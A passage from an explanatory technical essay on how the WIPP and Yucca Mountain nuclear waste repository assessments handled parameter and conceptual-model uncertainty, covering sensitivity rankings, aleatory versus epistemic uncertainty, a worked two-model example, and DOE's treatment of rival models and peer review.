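The analysts also plotted the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. Ground motion contributed most of the expected dose in the first 20,000 years, and igneous intrusion contributed the next largest share. The same two classes contributed most over the full million years, in a calculation that combined ground motion with ordinary corrosion.

### Which inputs mattered most

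To find out which inputs caused the spread between the curves, the analysts replaced the values of each input and of the expected dose with their ranks among the 300 samples. They then added inputs to a regression one at a time and, after each addition, recorded *R*², the share of the variation in the dose ranks that the included inputs accounted for. They also calculated partial rank correlations, which measure how closely the dose follows one input after allowing for the others.

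For the first 20,000 years, the dominant input was the stress threshold above which corrosion cracks can start in the outer layer of the waste packages. This layer is 2 centimeters of Alloy 22, a corrosion-resistant nickel alloy, and impacts during an earthquake can leave stress in it. The analysts sampled the threshold from between 90 and 105 percent of the alloy's yield strength, the stress at which it begins to deform permanently. At 10,000 years, this narrow range accounted for 88 percent of the variation in the ranks of the expected dose from ground motion. Over a million years, the three most important inputs were the stress threshold, the rate of igneous intrusions, and the temperature dependence of Alloy 22 corrosion.

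The 2008 ranking does not include earthquake frequency. The analysts described earthquakes with a hazard curve, which gives the yearly frequency of shaking above each strength. Seismologists were uncertain about this curve, but the assessment used only its mean.

In a follow-up, *Yucca Mountain 2008 Performance Assessment*, Helton and Sallaberry (2011) repeated the ground-motion calculation for the first 20,000 years with five possible hazard curves. They gave the middle curve a probability of 0.35, the two beside it 0.225 each and the two outermost 0.1 each, and left everything else unchanged. At 10,000 years, the stress threshold's share fell from 88 to 61 percent, and the hazard curve accounted for another 28 percent. The expected doses spread over a wider range, mainly because more of them were small, while the mean stayed close to its 2008 value.

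### What the ranking leaves out

A sensitivity ranking divides the spread in a calculation's results among the uncertain inputs. It helps guide research, and it also helps with checking, because an effect that nobody can explain physically may indicate an error in the programs.

The ranking leaves out any input that the analysts hold fixed. The hazard curve's share rose from zero to 28 percent when the analysts let it vary, although there was no new information about earthquakes. The ranking also depends on how wide a range the analysts give each input. Helton and Sallaberry warn that a different distribution for the stress threshold or the hazard curve could reverse the order of these two inputs.

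The analysis also attributes none of the variation in dose to the assumptions built into the models, because these are the same in all 300 samples. An intrusion always destroys every package, and intrusions arrive independently at a constant average rate. If volcanic activity at the site comes in clusters, no value of the sampled rate can represent that. An *R*² of 0.9 therefore means the listed inputs explain 90% of the variation among these calculated doses, but it does not measure how wrong the models might be.

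Using ranks keeps a few extreme doses from distorting the regression, but those doses can have a large influence on the mean, and the limit applies to the mean. An input that matters only in the few samples with the highest doses could have a low rank correlation and still affect compliance.

### Where does chance end and ignorance begin?

The assessment treats the number of defective packages as random and the probability of a defect as fixed but unknown. This seems natural before the packages are made. Once they are in the tunnels, each one either has a flaw or does not, and a better inspection might have found it. An analyst could then instead treat the number of flawed packages as an uncertain input and sample it in the outer calculation.

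Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, classify an uncertainty as epistemic if the modeler sees a possibility of reducing it with more data or better models, and as aleatory otherwise. Two competent analysts with different budgets could therefore classify the same input differently.

Whether uncertainty is classified as aleatory or epistemic also depends on how detailed the model is. *The Role of Epistemic Uncertainty Estimations in Seismic Safety Decision Making* attributes aleatory variability in earthquake studies to effects the model leaves out. A simpler model therefore has more aleatory and less epistemic uncertainty than a detailed one. For example, a model that ignores soil type treats the differences between soft and hard ground as random scatter. If the model includes soil type, uncertainty about the ground under a building becomes epistemic.

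Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* that the two kinds of uncertainty often occur together. Wind is random, but engineers estimate its long-term statistics from limited records, so they consider any model of that randomness partly epistemic. The hazard curve at Yucca Mountain also involves both kinds. The 2008 assessment used the mean curve, which in effect merged uncertainty about the frequency of earthquakes into the probability of an earthquake, and the follow-up separated the two again.

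A hypothetical example shows when this affects a decision. Suppose an event would cause a dose of 2,000 mrem, and half the experts put the chance that it has happened by a given year at 0.1 percent, while the other half put it at 1 percent. Treating this disagreement as epistemic gives two expected doses, 2 and 20 mrem, with a mean of 11. Averaging the probabilities first gives a single expected dose of 11 mrem. The site would meet a 15 mrem limit on the mean either way. If the rule instead required 95 percent of the curves to stay below 15 mrem, the site would fail under the first treatment and pass under the second.

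Both American repositories have to meet a limit on a mean, so reclassifying an input should have little effect on whether they comply, but it can greatly change how uncertain the result looks. *On the separation of aleatory and epistemic uncertainties in probabilistic assessments* (2016) uses simple examples to argue that labeling inputs and then nesting the calculations can lead people to misread the confidence bounds on a probability. In the invented case, the second treatment produces no bounds, and the plot no longer shows that the experts disagree.

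*Decision making with epistemic uncertainty under safety constraints* (2009), a study of earthquake-resistant buildings, finds that the best decision in a Bayesian analysis does not depend on whether the uncertainties are aleatory or epistemic, which gives some support to ignoring the distinction. However, it also finds that the best level of protection is higher than the normative level at the time of construction once the analysis allows for safety rules and for changes in epistemic uncertainty over time. This is presumably because new knowledge can raise the estimated hazard after construction, when strengthening the building costs more. A repository operator is in a similar position, since replacing a package alloy is much easier before burial.

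The question also comes up in decisions about extending the lives of nuclear reactors, which depend on estimates of the safety margins of important components. Unwin, Eslinger and Johnson (2013), in *Robustness of Decision Insights under Alternative Aleatory/Epistemic Uncertainty Classifications*, examine how the conclusions of a safety-margin analysis change when its inputs are reclassified between aleatory and epistemic. They leave open whether the distinction is real or mainly a habit inherited from earlier risk assessments, but they argue that anyone who believes it is real must establish a consistent and defensible basis for classifying each input.

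## Why can sampling over parameters hide doubt about the model itself?

The WIPP assessment used one set of linked models to produce all 300 of its curves, and the Yucca Mountain assessment used another set to produce its 300. Sampling changed the numbers fed into those models but not their structure. If the structure is wrong, all the curves share the error, and the distance between the highest and lowest curves does not measure its size. The curves therefore look like a complete picture of what the analysts did not know, even though they leave out doubt about the structure.

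### Every curve assumes the same structure

The argument takes only a few steps. An analyst chooses a model structure, *M*, and probability distributions for its parameters. A computer then draws *n* sets of parameter values and runs *M* with each one. Each run shows what would follow if *M* were right and its parameters had those values. Averaging over the runs approximates

Prob(release > *R* | *M*) = ∫ Prob(release > *R* | *u*, *M*) *p*(*u* | *M*) d*u*

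where *u* is again one set of values for the uncertain inputs. The left side no longer depends on *u*, because the integral covers every value the analyst thought possible. It still depends on *M*. A larger sample brings the average closer to the integral, with an error that shrinks roughly as 1/√*n*, so the analyst learns more exactly what *M* implies. None of the extra runs is evidence about whether *M* is right.

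The distributions also depend on the model, which is why *M* appears in *p*(*u* | *M*). Helton and colleagues write that the degree of belief behind the WIPP distributions is "conditional on the numerical, spatial and temporal resolution of the models selected for use". Taken literally, this concerns only resolution. The permeability of a large grid block is an average over a lot of rock and can differ from what a laboratory measures on a small core. A distribution for that permeability therefore makes sense only with the grid it was meant for.

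Helton and colleagues go further in their formal definitions. In their paper on the structure of the assessment, they define the set of uncertain inputs as all those that are possibly correct "to use in the WIPP PA models", where PA stands for performance assessment. They add that analysts who knew the correct inputs precisely could determine the CCDF with certainty. This assumes, as Helton also states, that the analysts have developed the models to the point where appropriate inputs would give appropriate results. Any calculation of this kind needs such an assumption, but a critic of the models disputes it.

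The three repeated samples at WIPP did not test the premise. They would presumably have agreed just as closely if the models had left out an important process. *Uncertainty and the "Sharpness" of the Performance Assessment Tool*, a paper on Yucca Mountain, similarly distinguishes precision, which is how closely repeated calculations agree, from accuracy, which is how well they match what the repository will do. Nobody can verify accuracy over such long periods, so the paper treats it as a matter of professional judgment about the conceptual model.

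### An example with two models

Suppose analysts have two rival models of a site. They take the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of each calculated release to the regulatory limit, so 0 means a release at the limit and −3 means a thousandth of the limit. When they sample the parameters of model A, the logarithms follow a normal distribution with a mean of −3 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Model B gives a normal distribution with a mean of −1 and the same standard deviation.

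Under model A, the limit is six standard deviations above the mean, and the chance of exceeding it is about one in a billion. Under model B, the limit is only two standard deviations above the mean, and the chance is about 2.3 percent. Now suppose the analysts give B a model weight of 10 percent, meaning that they assign it that probability of being the right model of the two. The overall chance is

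0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 0.0228 ≈ 0.0023

or about 0.23 percent, which is 1 in 440. This is more than two million times the chance that A gives alone, even though the analysts still think A is probably right.

Running A more often would not have revealed this. Increasing the number of runs from 300 to 30,000 reduces the standard error of the mean logarithm from about 0.03 to about 0.003, but the mean stays at −3. If B is right, the mean is −1, and a typical release is a hundred times larger.

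The example assumes the 10 percent weight, and a figure like that is much harder to justify for a real site. However, the conclusion does not depend much on the exact weight. B would contribute less than A only if the weight on B were below about 1 in 23 million, and hardly anyone could claim to be that sure about how water moves through a mountain.

The variance of the logarithm can also be split into a part within the models and a part between them. The part within is the average of the two models' own variances, and both of these are 0.5², or 0.25. The part between comes from the distance between the two means. The overall mean is 0.9 × (−3) + 0.1 × (−1) = −2.8, so this part is

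0.9 × (−3 + 2.8)² + 0.1 × (−1 + 2.8)² = 0.036 + 0.324 = 0.36

The total variance is 0.61, of which 0.36, or 59 percent, comes from doubt about which model is right. An analyst who samples only the parameters of A reports a variance of 0.25. A sensitivity ranking like the one for Yucca Mountain would then leave out the 0.36, even if it divided the 0.25 very successfully among the parameters of A.

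The following table repeats the calculation for other weights.

| Weight on model B | Chance of exceeding the limit | Variance within models | Variance between models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1 billion | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1% | 1 in 4,400 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| 10% | 1 in 440 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 1 in 88 | 0.25 | 1.00 |

The row for 1 percent shows that variance can be a poor guide to rare outcomes. Doubt about the model accounts for only about a seventh of the variance in that row, but including it makes the calculated probability of exceeding the limit about 230,000 times higher than under A alone.

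Analysts could also reach 0.23 percent by widening the distributions in model A until the standard deviation of the logarithm was 1.06, about twice its original value. But they would have no measurements to justify this. The wider distributions would also give a 3 percent chance of releases below a hundred-thousandth of the limit, although such low releases are extremely unlikely under both models.

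Doubt about the model doesn't always change the decision. Under limits like those for WIPP, this site would still pass with a 10 percent weight on B, because the chance of exceeding the limit would be 0.23 percent, well below 1 in 10, and the chance of exceeding ten times the limit would be about 3 in a million. The average release would be about 11 times higher than under A alone, and more than 90 percent of it would come from B. That increase would matter more at a site like Yucca Mountain, where the limit applies to a mean, if the mean were already fairly close to the limit.

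### Why a good fit to past data is not enough

Modelers usually calibrate a groundwater model by adjusting its parameters until it reproduces past measurements, such as water levels in wells. A good fit can make the model's structure seem right even when it is wrong. Bredehoeft (2003), in *From Models to Performance Assessment*, warns that modelers can often calibrate a wrong or incomplete conceptual model adequately, because the parameters take on values that make up for the error.

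Suppose that water at the invented site from earlier moves only through cracks that occupy a thousandth of the rock, but the analysts believe it moves through pores that occupy 15 percent. They put dye into one well and watch for it in another, 10 meters away. The pore model predicts that the dye will take 30 years to arrive, but it takes about ten weeks. The analysts lower the pore fraction in their model from 0.15 to 0.001, and the model now matches the test exactly.

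They then use the calibrated model for a radioactive element that sticks to minerals, with a *K*d of 1 milliliter per gram. The model still assumes that the element can stick to the whole mass of the rock, so it predicts that the element takes about 138,000 years to travel 3 kilometers. In fact the element travels through the cracks, where there is nothing to stick to, and arrives in 60 years. Calibration corrected the prediction for the dye, but the travel time predicted for the element is still more than 2,000 times too long.

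Enemark, Peeters and colleagues (2019) write in *Hydrogeological conceptual model building and testing* that calibrating an inadequate conceptual model can bias its parameters. The bias does most harm when modelers predict something of a different kind from the calibration data, or over a longer period, and a repository assessment usually involves both.

Analysts sometimes have a warning that the model may be wrong. In the invented case, laboratory tests on the rock would show a pore fraction near 15 percent, so a fitted value of 0.1 percent should make them suspicious. Without an independent measurement of the pore fraction, they would have no such warning. More measurements of the same kind may not help either. Water levels at this site depend on the conductivity and the slope, which are the same in both models, so a century of water levels would fit both equally well.

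In a 1988 exercise where the right answer was known, graduate students calibrated a groundwater model by hand and used it to forecast water levels in pumping wells after changes to a river. The quality of a forecast was unrelated to how well the student had calibrated the model. *Revisiting “An Exercise in Groundwater Model Calibration and Prediction” after 30 years* reports a new attempt with modern software, which showed that the calibration problem had no unique solution because the only data were water levels. The exercise was idealized, so it shows that a good fit can mislead, but not how often this happens in professional work.

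In *Ground-water models cannot be validated*, Konikow and Bredehoeft (1992) draw a similar conclusion from real cases, including one on bedded salt in New Mexico, the kind of rock that surrounds WIPP. They value models but want hydrologists to stop using the words "validation" and "verification", which they find misleading.

Bredehoeft also borrows a rule of thumb from petroleum engineers, who call calibration "history matching". A model that matches ten years of history can predict the next ten with reasonable confidence, but confidence falls quickly after that. By this rule, no record could support a prediction for 10,000 years. Bredehoeft therefore argues for observing a repository for perhaps 300 to 1,000 years before closing it. This would reveal some errors, but it would cover at most a tenth of the 10,000-year period for WIPP. It would also require institutions to look after the waste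 for centuries, which geologic disposal is meant to make unnecessary.

### How often is the conceptual model wrong?

In *The conceptualization model problem* (2005), Bredehoeft defines a "surprise" as new data that invalidate the prevailing conceptual model. A parameter value outside its expected range would not count. From limited data, he estimated that surprises occurred in 20 to 30 percent of model analyses.

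This figure could be wrong in either direction. It could be too low because people discover surprises only where they collect new data, so some wrong models must have escaped notice. But it could be too high if hydrologists are more likely to revisit and write about models that failed. The data also come from groundwater studies in general, whereas repository projects spend far more on investigating their sites. There is some independent evidence that the problem has practical consequences. Some systems that use aquifers to store and treat water did not deliver the expected water quality, and *Solute-Transport Predictive Uncertainty in Alternative Water Supply, Storage, and Treatment Systems* (2016) attributes these failures to errors in the conceptual model, because conditions underground were less favorable than the planners had recognized or considered.

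If the figure is roughly right, the 10 percent weight in the two-model example looks modest beside it, although the two numbers measure different things. A surprise shows that the old model was invalid, but the better model may predict a smaller release or nearly the same one. The weight on B is the probability of a particular error that makes releases a hundred times larger.

A performance assessment also links many models, and Bredehoeft argues that this multiplies the uncertainty of a single model. For example, if an assessment used five models and each independently had a 20 percent chance of a surprise, the chance of at least one surprise would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 percent. Real models are not independent, and an error in one may hardly affect the release, so this calculation shows only roughly how the risk accumulates.

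Bredehoeft sees no easy solution. He recommends collecting as much data as feasible with every applicable method, because a different kind of measurement may contradict a model that the existing data support. He also says analysts should accept that the conceptual model may change dramatically. He still considers models usable, but thinks they carry an uncertainty that people often overlook and that gets worse in long-term predictions.

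### The case made by Konikow and Ewing

In 1998 DOE completed an analysis of Yucca Mountain and declared there were no "show stoppers". Rodney Ewing, then a geologist at the University of Michigan, objected to the method itself, according to University of Michigan News' *Expert suggests way of assessing safety of nuclear waste disposal site*. He and the hydrologist Leonard Konikow later posed the objection as a question in the title of a two-page article, *Is a probabilistic performance assessment enough?* (1999).

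*Performance assessments of nuclear waste repositories*, a longer paper from the same year by Ewing and colleagues, is a dialogue between two "skeptics" and two "proponents". Konikow is one of its four authors, and he and Ewing are presumably the skeptics. The skeptics accept that performance assessment helps to organize the research a repository needs, but they call the process, at least as practiced then, essentially unscientific. They argue that conceptual uncertainties can be so great that the results deserve confidence only over short periods, whereas geologic disposal is meant to isolate waste for very long ones.

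The proponents agree that the process is unscientific, but only in the sense that it is an engineering analysis, which uses existing knowledge to support a public decision rather than to discover anything new about nature. They think simple models can give regulators useful and objective information if the models are scientifically acceptable. This is a good answer to the charge that performance assessment is bad science. But the proponents also say that virtually all of its scientific content enters while analysts are building the models. If so, later sampling cannot make up for what the analysts did not know.

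Ewing (2004) concludes in *Performance Assessments of Geologic Repositories for High-Level Nuclear Waste* that an assessment is necessary for understanding a site but not sufficient for judging its safety. One of his reasons is that many processes are nonlinear and strongly linked, so the whole system may behave in ways that nobody can predict from its parts. Sampling the parameters of the linked models would reveal such behavior only if the models included the links that cause it.

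He repeated the conclusion in *Standards & Regulations for the Geologic Disposal of Spent Nuclear Fuel* (2011), a paper for the Blue Ribbon Commission on America's Nuclear Future. By then he had reviewed the assessments for both sites. He lists eight sources of error, starting with a wrong conceptual model. Wrong parameters or parameter distributions are one of the eight, as are oversimplified models and an incomplete description of the geology. In his judgment, performance assessments generally do not deal adequately with conceptual model uncertainty. He doesn't estimate how much each source contributes, so the list doesn't show that parameter errors matter less than errors in the model's structure.

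Ewing also warns that an optimistic assumption about one barrier can hide the importance of another. If a model assumes that the metal canisters last a very long time, the calculated releases will hardly depend on how durable the waste inside is. A sensitivity analysis will then rank the waste's durability as unimportant, and the project may stop studying it, although it could be very important if the canister model is wrong. Ewing would therefore test each barrier as independently as possible. If the regulatory period is 2,000 years and the canisters should last 5,000, he would also require the repository to meet the limit without any canisters, so that it could tolerate any error in the canister model.

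For periods beyond a few thousand years, Ewing would base the decision on a safety case built from geological evidence rather than on a calculated dose. One example of such evidence is what happened to radioactive elements at Oklo in Gabon, where natural nuclear reactors ran about two billion years ago. This record covers a far longer period than any experiment can. But using it requires an argument that the rock and water at Oklo resemble those at the repository in the ways that matter, and that argument is also a conceptual model.

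### Helton's reply

Helton and colleagues answer people who distrust Monte Carlo analysis, which means calculating with random samples. They point out that it is just a way to approximate an integral, and ask whether anyone would complain if the analysts had used Gaussian quadrature, a standard method that evaluates a function at a few carefully chosen points. They write that concern, if warranted, should be about the function being integrated or the probability space. The only concern about the sampling itself should be whether it has converged and is accurate enough.

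The two-model example supports them. The figure of one in a billion for model A came from a formula for the normal distribution, without any sampling. It is just as misleading as a figure from random samples would be, because both leave out model B.

Their approach can also include B, since Helton counts a label for the model in use as a parameter. With 300 random draws and a 10 percent weight on B, about 30 draws would use B. There is about an even chance that none of the 300 releases would exceed the limit. But the 30 or so releases from B would form a separate group around a tenth of the limit, so plotting the sampled results would reveal the doubt about the model.

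In effect, the analyst is now calculating

Prob(release > *R*) = Σ *w*ᵢ Prob(release > *R* | *M*ᵢ)

where *w*ᵢ is the weight of model *M*ᵢ. The 1996 WIPP assessment did something like this for one process when it sampled the flag for gas generation by microbes. Enemark and colleagues also see no fundamental difference between sampling parameters and sampling models. On this view, several rival models together are a single model of everything the analysts know they are unsure about.

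The reply is harder to put into practice. The documentation for PEST, a program for calibrating models, defines a parameter just as broadly, as any aspect of a model that can be adjusted. It concludes that fully recognizing uncertainty would mean making just about every aspect of the model's design adjustable. Enemark and colleagues note that modelers can turn conceptual uncertainty into parameter uncertainty by adding processes and detail to one model, but such models quickly become too slow to use.

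Rival models may also need different inputs. The pore fraction has a different meaning when water flows only through cracks than when it fills all the pores. An analyst who adds a label therefore has to develop separate distributions for each model, and probably run each one separately. With models as slow as WIPP's, this would take substantial work and computing time. A project thus has a practical reason to settle on one structure early, even if its mathematics would allow several.

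### The models nobody included

Helton's reply refutes the objection to sampling, but not the objection that the set of models is incomplete. Any model missing from the set gets a weight of zero, whether the analysts rejected it for good reasons or never thought of it.

WIPP's analysts screened features, events and processes to check whether their set of futures included every significant occurrence, a question Helton calls "completeness". The screening also gives some protection against missing models, because it can reveal a process that the models leave out. It is less useful for deciding how the processes connect. Two models can both include water, cracks and minerals that can hold radioactive elements, yet disagree about whether the elements ever reach the minerals.

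Enemark and colleagues describe the ideal as a set of models that do not overlap and together cover every possibility. They cite several authors who consider complete coverage impossible in practice, because it would have to include explanations that no current data suggest. They adopt the advice in *A Comprehensive Strategy of Hydrogeologic Modeling and Uncertainty Analysis*, Neuman and Wierenga's 2003 report for the NRC, to keep building alternatives until no other plausible explanation can be found. Modelers who do this should still meet fewer surprises than those who defend one model. But *A review of conceptual model uncertainty in groundwater research* reports that modelers rarely define and test several hypotheses, although many conceptual models can explain the available data.

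Analysts can put bounds on the effect of models missing from their list. Suppose they assign a probability *w*₀ to none of their models being adequate. They can't calculate the chance of a large release in that case, but it must lie between 0 and 1. The overall chance is therefore at least the weighted sum for the models they have, and at most that sum plus *w*₀. In the two-model example, if they take 1 percent from the weight on A and set it aside for unknown models, the chance of exceeding the limit is between 0.23 and 1.23 percent. Running A or B more often cannot narrow this range. The range also shows why a result like one in a billion can be correct for a model but still be a poor estimate for the site.

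A wide margin below the limit helps because a missing model would have to differ greatly from the others to change the decision. In WIPP's verification test, the mean curve was below the limit by factors of about 8 and 26 at the two regulated probabilities. The factor of 100 between models A and B is invented, so it can't show whether WIPP's margin is large enough. That depends on how much the results of real rival models of a site differ.

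## What did the WIPP and Yucca Mountain applications do with rival conceptual models?

Both projects considered rival models but kept most of them out of the calculations that produced their curves. The WIPP analysts sampled a few, using variables that switch between models, and DOE explained in writing why it had not used the others. The Yucca Mountain project generally used one model for each process. If it could not tell which of several models was right, it could use a more conservative one, meaning one that predicts larger releases or doses. The regulations allowed both approaches.

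### What the rules require

For WIPP, the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 194.23 Models and computer codes* requires DOE to describe any plausible alternative conceptual models "seriously considered but not used" and to explain why it did not think they portrayed the repository accurately. *§ 194.27 Peer review* requires independent experts to follow a 1988 NRC guide, NUREG-1297, when they review the models DOE selected.

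The NRC's rule for Yucca Mountain, 10 CFR 63.114, requires more. DOE must consider alternative conceptual models that are consistent with the available data and current scientific understanding, and evaluate how they affect the repository's performance. It can do this evaluation in a side calculation.

None of the three rules requires DOE to assign probabilities to rival models. EPA does require a probability distribution for every uncertain parameter at WIPP, so uncertainty about a parameter can widen the family of curves. DOE can address uncertainty about a model with a written explanation alone. Section 194.23 is also worded as if DOE can identify what is wrong with each rival, and it has no provision for a rival that fits the evidence as well as the chosen model.

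### Switches in the WIPP sample

Six of the 57 sampled variables at WIPP are selectors, which Helton and colleagues call "pointer variables". One sets the permeability of the crushed salt in the shaft seals from a continuous range. Each of the other five selects among discrete settings, with the following probabilities.

| Variable | What it selects | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| WMICDFLG | Microbes break down nothing, only cellulose, or cellulose, plastic and rubber | 50%, 25%, 25% |
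| ANHBCVGP | The Brooks-Corey or the van Genuchten-Parker model of flow in anhydrite | 60%, 40% |
| WOXSTAT | Which oxidation states plutonium and uranium take | 50%, 50% |
| CTRAN | One of 100 maps of how easily the Culebra transmits water | 1% each |
| BPVOL | One of 32 settings that determine the volume of pressurized brine | About 3% each |

WMICDFLG represents doubt about whether microbes will digest the paper, cloth, plastic and rubber in the waste, which would produce gas. Because Latin hypercube sampling covers each distribution evenly, 50 of the 100 sets in each sample have no microbial gas, 25 have gas from cellulose alone, and 25 have gas from cellulose, plastic and rubber. This variable was one of the inputs that contributed most to the uncertainty in the repository's pressure. A borehole can release loose waste or brine only if that pressure is above about 8 megapascals, roughly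 80 times atmospheric pressure.

ANHBCVGP is a choice between two sets of equations. When gas and brine share the pores of a rock, each gets in the other's way, and a relative permeability gives the fraction of the rock's normal permeability that remains for each fluid. If *S* is the share of the usable pore space that brine fills, the standard Brooks-Corey formula for brine is

*k* = *S*^((2 + 3λ)/λ)

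and the van Genuchten-Parker formula is

*k* = √*S* × [1 − (1 − *S*^(1/*m*))^*m*]²

where λ describes how varied the pore sizes are. Rival models often need different inputs, but the analysts avoided that problem here by setting *m* = λ/(1 + λ), so one sampled value of λ serves both formulas.

The two formulas still give different relative permeabilities. With λ at its mean of 0.644 and brine filling half the usable space, Brooks-Corey gives about 0.0145 and van Genuchten-Parker about 0.0035, so brine flows about four times more easily under Brooks-Corey. The lowest λ in the sampled range, 0.491, reduces the Brooks-Corey value only to 0.0074. An analyst who sampled λ but used only Brooks-Corey would therefore miss the lower van Genuchten-Parker value.

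In the 1996 results, this choice probably had little effect on compliance because no release reached the site boundary through the anhydrite layers. It could have affected the drilling releases only indirectly, by changing the pressure and the amount of brine in the repository.

The other selectors are less clearly choices between conceptual models. All 100 Culebra maps belong to one model, which treats the layer as a flat sheet. The analysts originally meant BPVOL to choose among 32 maps of the area under the repository. They divided the area into five regions, and each map showed a different combination of regions with and without pressurized brine. When they learned more about the brine, they abandoned these maps and used BPVOL only to set the brine's volume, from 32,000 to 160,000 cubic meters.

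These variables show that an assessment can sample rival models in practice, but the analysts built switches for only a few of their choices. EPA's *CARD No. 23 Models and Computer Codes*, part of the agency's review of the application, lists 24 conceptual models on subjects from the shape of the repository to climate change.

### The rivals that DOE described

DOE's 1996 WIPP application did not discuss alternative models in detail, although the rule required it to describe them. EPA asked for a complete discussion in December 1996, and DOE replied in February 1997 with a table of the alternatives it had seriously considered. DOE also said that some of its models had no obvious alternative.

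About half the entries in DOE's table concern simplifications, such as calculating in two dimensions instead of three. The following examples show the range of reasons DOE gave for its choices.

| Subject | Model DOE used | Rival | DOE's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repository geometry | Two dimensions | Three dimensions | The results do not differ significantly |
| Brine entering the repository | Flows from distant salt through natural pores | Flows only through pores opened by digging, or mainly through clay layers | The chosen model's results cover those of the rivals, and it is unclear which is most realistic |
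| Fracturing of the anhydrite | Spreads outward evenly | Follows preferred directions | The rival is unlikely |
| Dissolved radioactive elements | Chemical equilibrium sets the concentration | Only the amount in the waste limits the concentration | The rival is too conservative and unrealistic |
| Radioactive elements on colloids (tiny suspended particles) | Fixed limits for some particles and chemical relationships for others | Full chemical equilibrium | The rival is too complicated and too uncertain to model |

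These reasons are not equally good. Leaving out a rival model does little harm if a calculation shows that it hardly changes the result, at least while the rest of the assessment stays the same. But when a rival is "too uncertain to model", that uncertainty is the kind an uncertainty analysis should include. DOE had a practical reason to avoid a model whose chemistry it could not specify, but the curves left out that part of DOE's uncertainty.

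DOE also applied conservatism inconsistently. It chose the brine inflow model partly because that model's results covered the other possibilities, but rejected a model of dissolved elements as too conservative. Each choice may be sensible, but together they make it hard to say whether the overall result is a best estimate or an upper bound.

DOE had to decide how to represent cracks and pores in the Culebra, the same choice as at the invented site described earlier. It used a double-porosity model to calculate how dissolved elements move, in which water flows along cracks and the elements diffuse from the cracks into still water in the rock. It rejected a single-porosity model and one that represents cracks individually. It treated the Culebra as a uniform porous layer when calculating water flow.

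EPA also asked about treating the Culebra as unconfined, meaning that no tight layer above it holds its water under pressure. DOE tested this in a sensitivity analysis, and EPA accepted the original treatment because the change had little effect. The test went beyond § 194.23, which requires only a description and an explanation.

### Eleven of 24 models failed the first peer review

A panel of outside experts began reviewing the 24 models in April 1996. DOE's *Conceptual Models Peer Review Plan* called for experts in groundwater flow, shaft seals, rock mechanics and the chemistry of the disposal rooms. EPA's *CARD No. 27 Peer Review* gives the results:

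| Date | Newly accepted | Still inadequate |
|---|---|---|
| First review, from April 1996 | 13 | 11 |
| October 1996 | 9 | 2 |
| January 1997 | 0 | 2 |
| April 1997 | 1 | 1 |

The first failure rate, 46 percent, cannot be compared directly with Bredehoeft's estimate that new data contradict 20 to 30 percent of conceptual models. The panel was deciding whether DOE had shown a model to be adequate for the assessment, so a sound model could fail because it was poorly explained. In October 1996, the panel accepted nine more after DOE presented revised models, further information and replies to the panel's criticisms, so some of the 11 may have had little wrong with their physics.

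DOE had changed its procedures so that it could resubmit a rejected model to the panel. This gave DOE a reason to fix problems, but it also meant that a model could get several chances to pass. EPA audited the process in February 1997 and found gaps in the records of panel members' independence. Many members had worked, or were working, with DOE or its contractors, but EPA found no evidence of a genuine conflict of interest. EPA disregarded DOE's summaries of how the panel reacted to DOE's replies, because DOE had no records to support them.

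By January 1997, only the models of chemical conditions and spallings were still inadequate in the panel's view. The panel never accepted the spallings model, but it accepted the chemical model in April after seeing new experimental data on magnesium oxide, which workers pack around the waste to control its chemistry.

### How DOE settled the spallings problem

The 1996 model calculated only the final state of the waste after gas had forced some of it up a borehole, and the panel objected that the model did not fully represent the mechanisms that might drive the waste out. DOE then built a more detailed model, which follows the event from the moment the drill enters the repository until the stresses in the waste are too weak to break more of it loose. Several methods of calculating these releases gave similar results, all well below the 1996 model's. According to EPA, DOE's later modeling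 showed that the 1996 model overestimated releases by up to 10 times or more.

In April 1997, DOE asked the panel whether the old model's results were reasonable, but specifically not whether the model was adequate. The panel replied that the model was still inadequate but its results were reasonable. EPA agreed, so it certified WIPP in 1998 without an accepted model of this process.

For the verification test, EPA had DOE replace the spallings model with a range of volumes. Whenever the pressure exceeded 8 megapascals, the analysts drew a volume between 0.5 and 4 cubic meters, with every value equally likely. The range came from the rejected model's calculations for the 1996 assessment, so those results still determined how much waste could escape.

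This was a reasonable solution if the detailed model was right about the mechanism. But agreement between several calculations of one mechanism is little evidence about mechanisms they all leave out. Public commenters pointed out that DOE had modeled only a blowout, and they wanted it to consider gas slowly eroding the waste and waste jamming the drill pipe. Evidence that the 1996 model overestimated blowouts did not by itself show that DOE could ignore these other processes.

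DOE eventually developed a replacement spallings model. A peer review panel found it "generally sound in its structure and reasonableness" (DOE, *Spallings Conceptual Model Peer Review Report*, 2003), and DOE used it in the 2004 assessment, according to EPA's *CRA04 CARD 23* (2006). The model has since changed, and *DRSPALL* (Kicker, Herrick and colleagues, 2016) examined how a modification to the spallings computer program affected the performance assessment.

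### The Yucca Mountain procedure

The Yucca Mountain project had a standard procedure for rival models. Specialists in each process, such as corrosion or groundwater flow, identified possible models, dropped those that the data contradicted, and checked whether the rest gave different results for their part of the repository. If the difference mattered, the project could include more than one model in the full assessment or use the more conservative one.

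In laboratory tests, for example, the Alloy 22 used for the outer layer of the waste packages corroded more slowly over time, presumably because a protective film formed on the metal. One possible model therefore lets the corrosion rate keep falling. The Yucca Mountain project instead assumed a constant rate at a given temperature, which makes the packages thin faster.

In a hypothetical five-year test, corrosion removes 50 nanometers of metal. If the average rate of 10 nanometers a year continues for a million years, corrosion removes 1 centimeter, which is a large part of the layer. If the depth of corrosion instead grows with the square root of time, corrosion removes 50 × √200,000 nanometers, or about 0.02 millimeters. Both models fit the total loss in the test, but their predictions differ by a factor of nearly 450.

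The NRC staff reviewed the assessment one process at a time. Under their review plan, they had to check that DOE had considered alternative approaches consistent with the data and accounted for the results and limitations of those approaches. In the part of their safety evaluation published in 2014, the staff accepted the constant corrosion rate as conservative. They also concluded that, subject to conditions, the repository would meet the post-closure requirements.

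The staff had to decide whether the application met the rules, and a pessimistic model can be good enough for that even if a more realistic one exists, so their acceptance does not mean the constant rate is the best description of corrosion. It also did not settle the matter legally, because opponents of the repository, including Nevada, could have challenged DOE's models in the licensing hearing, which is suspended.

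### Is the conservative model a safe choice?

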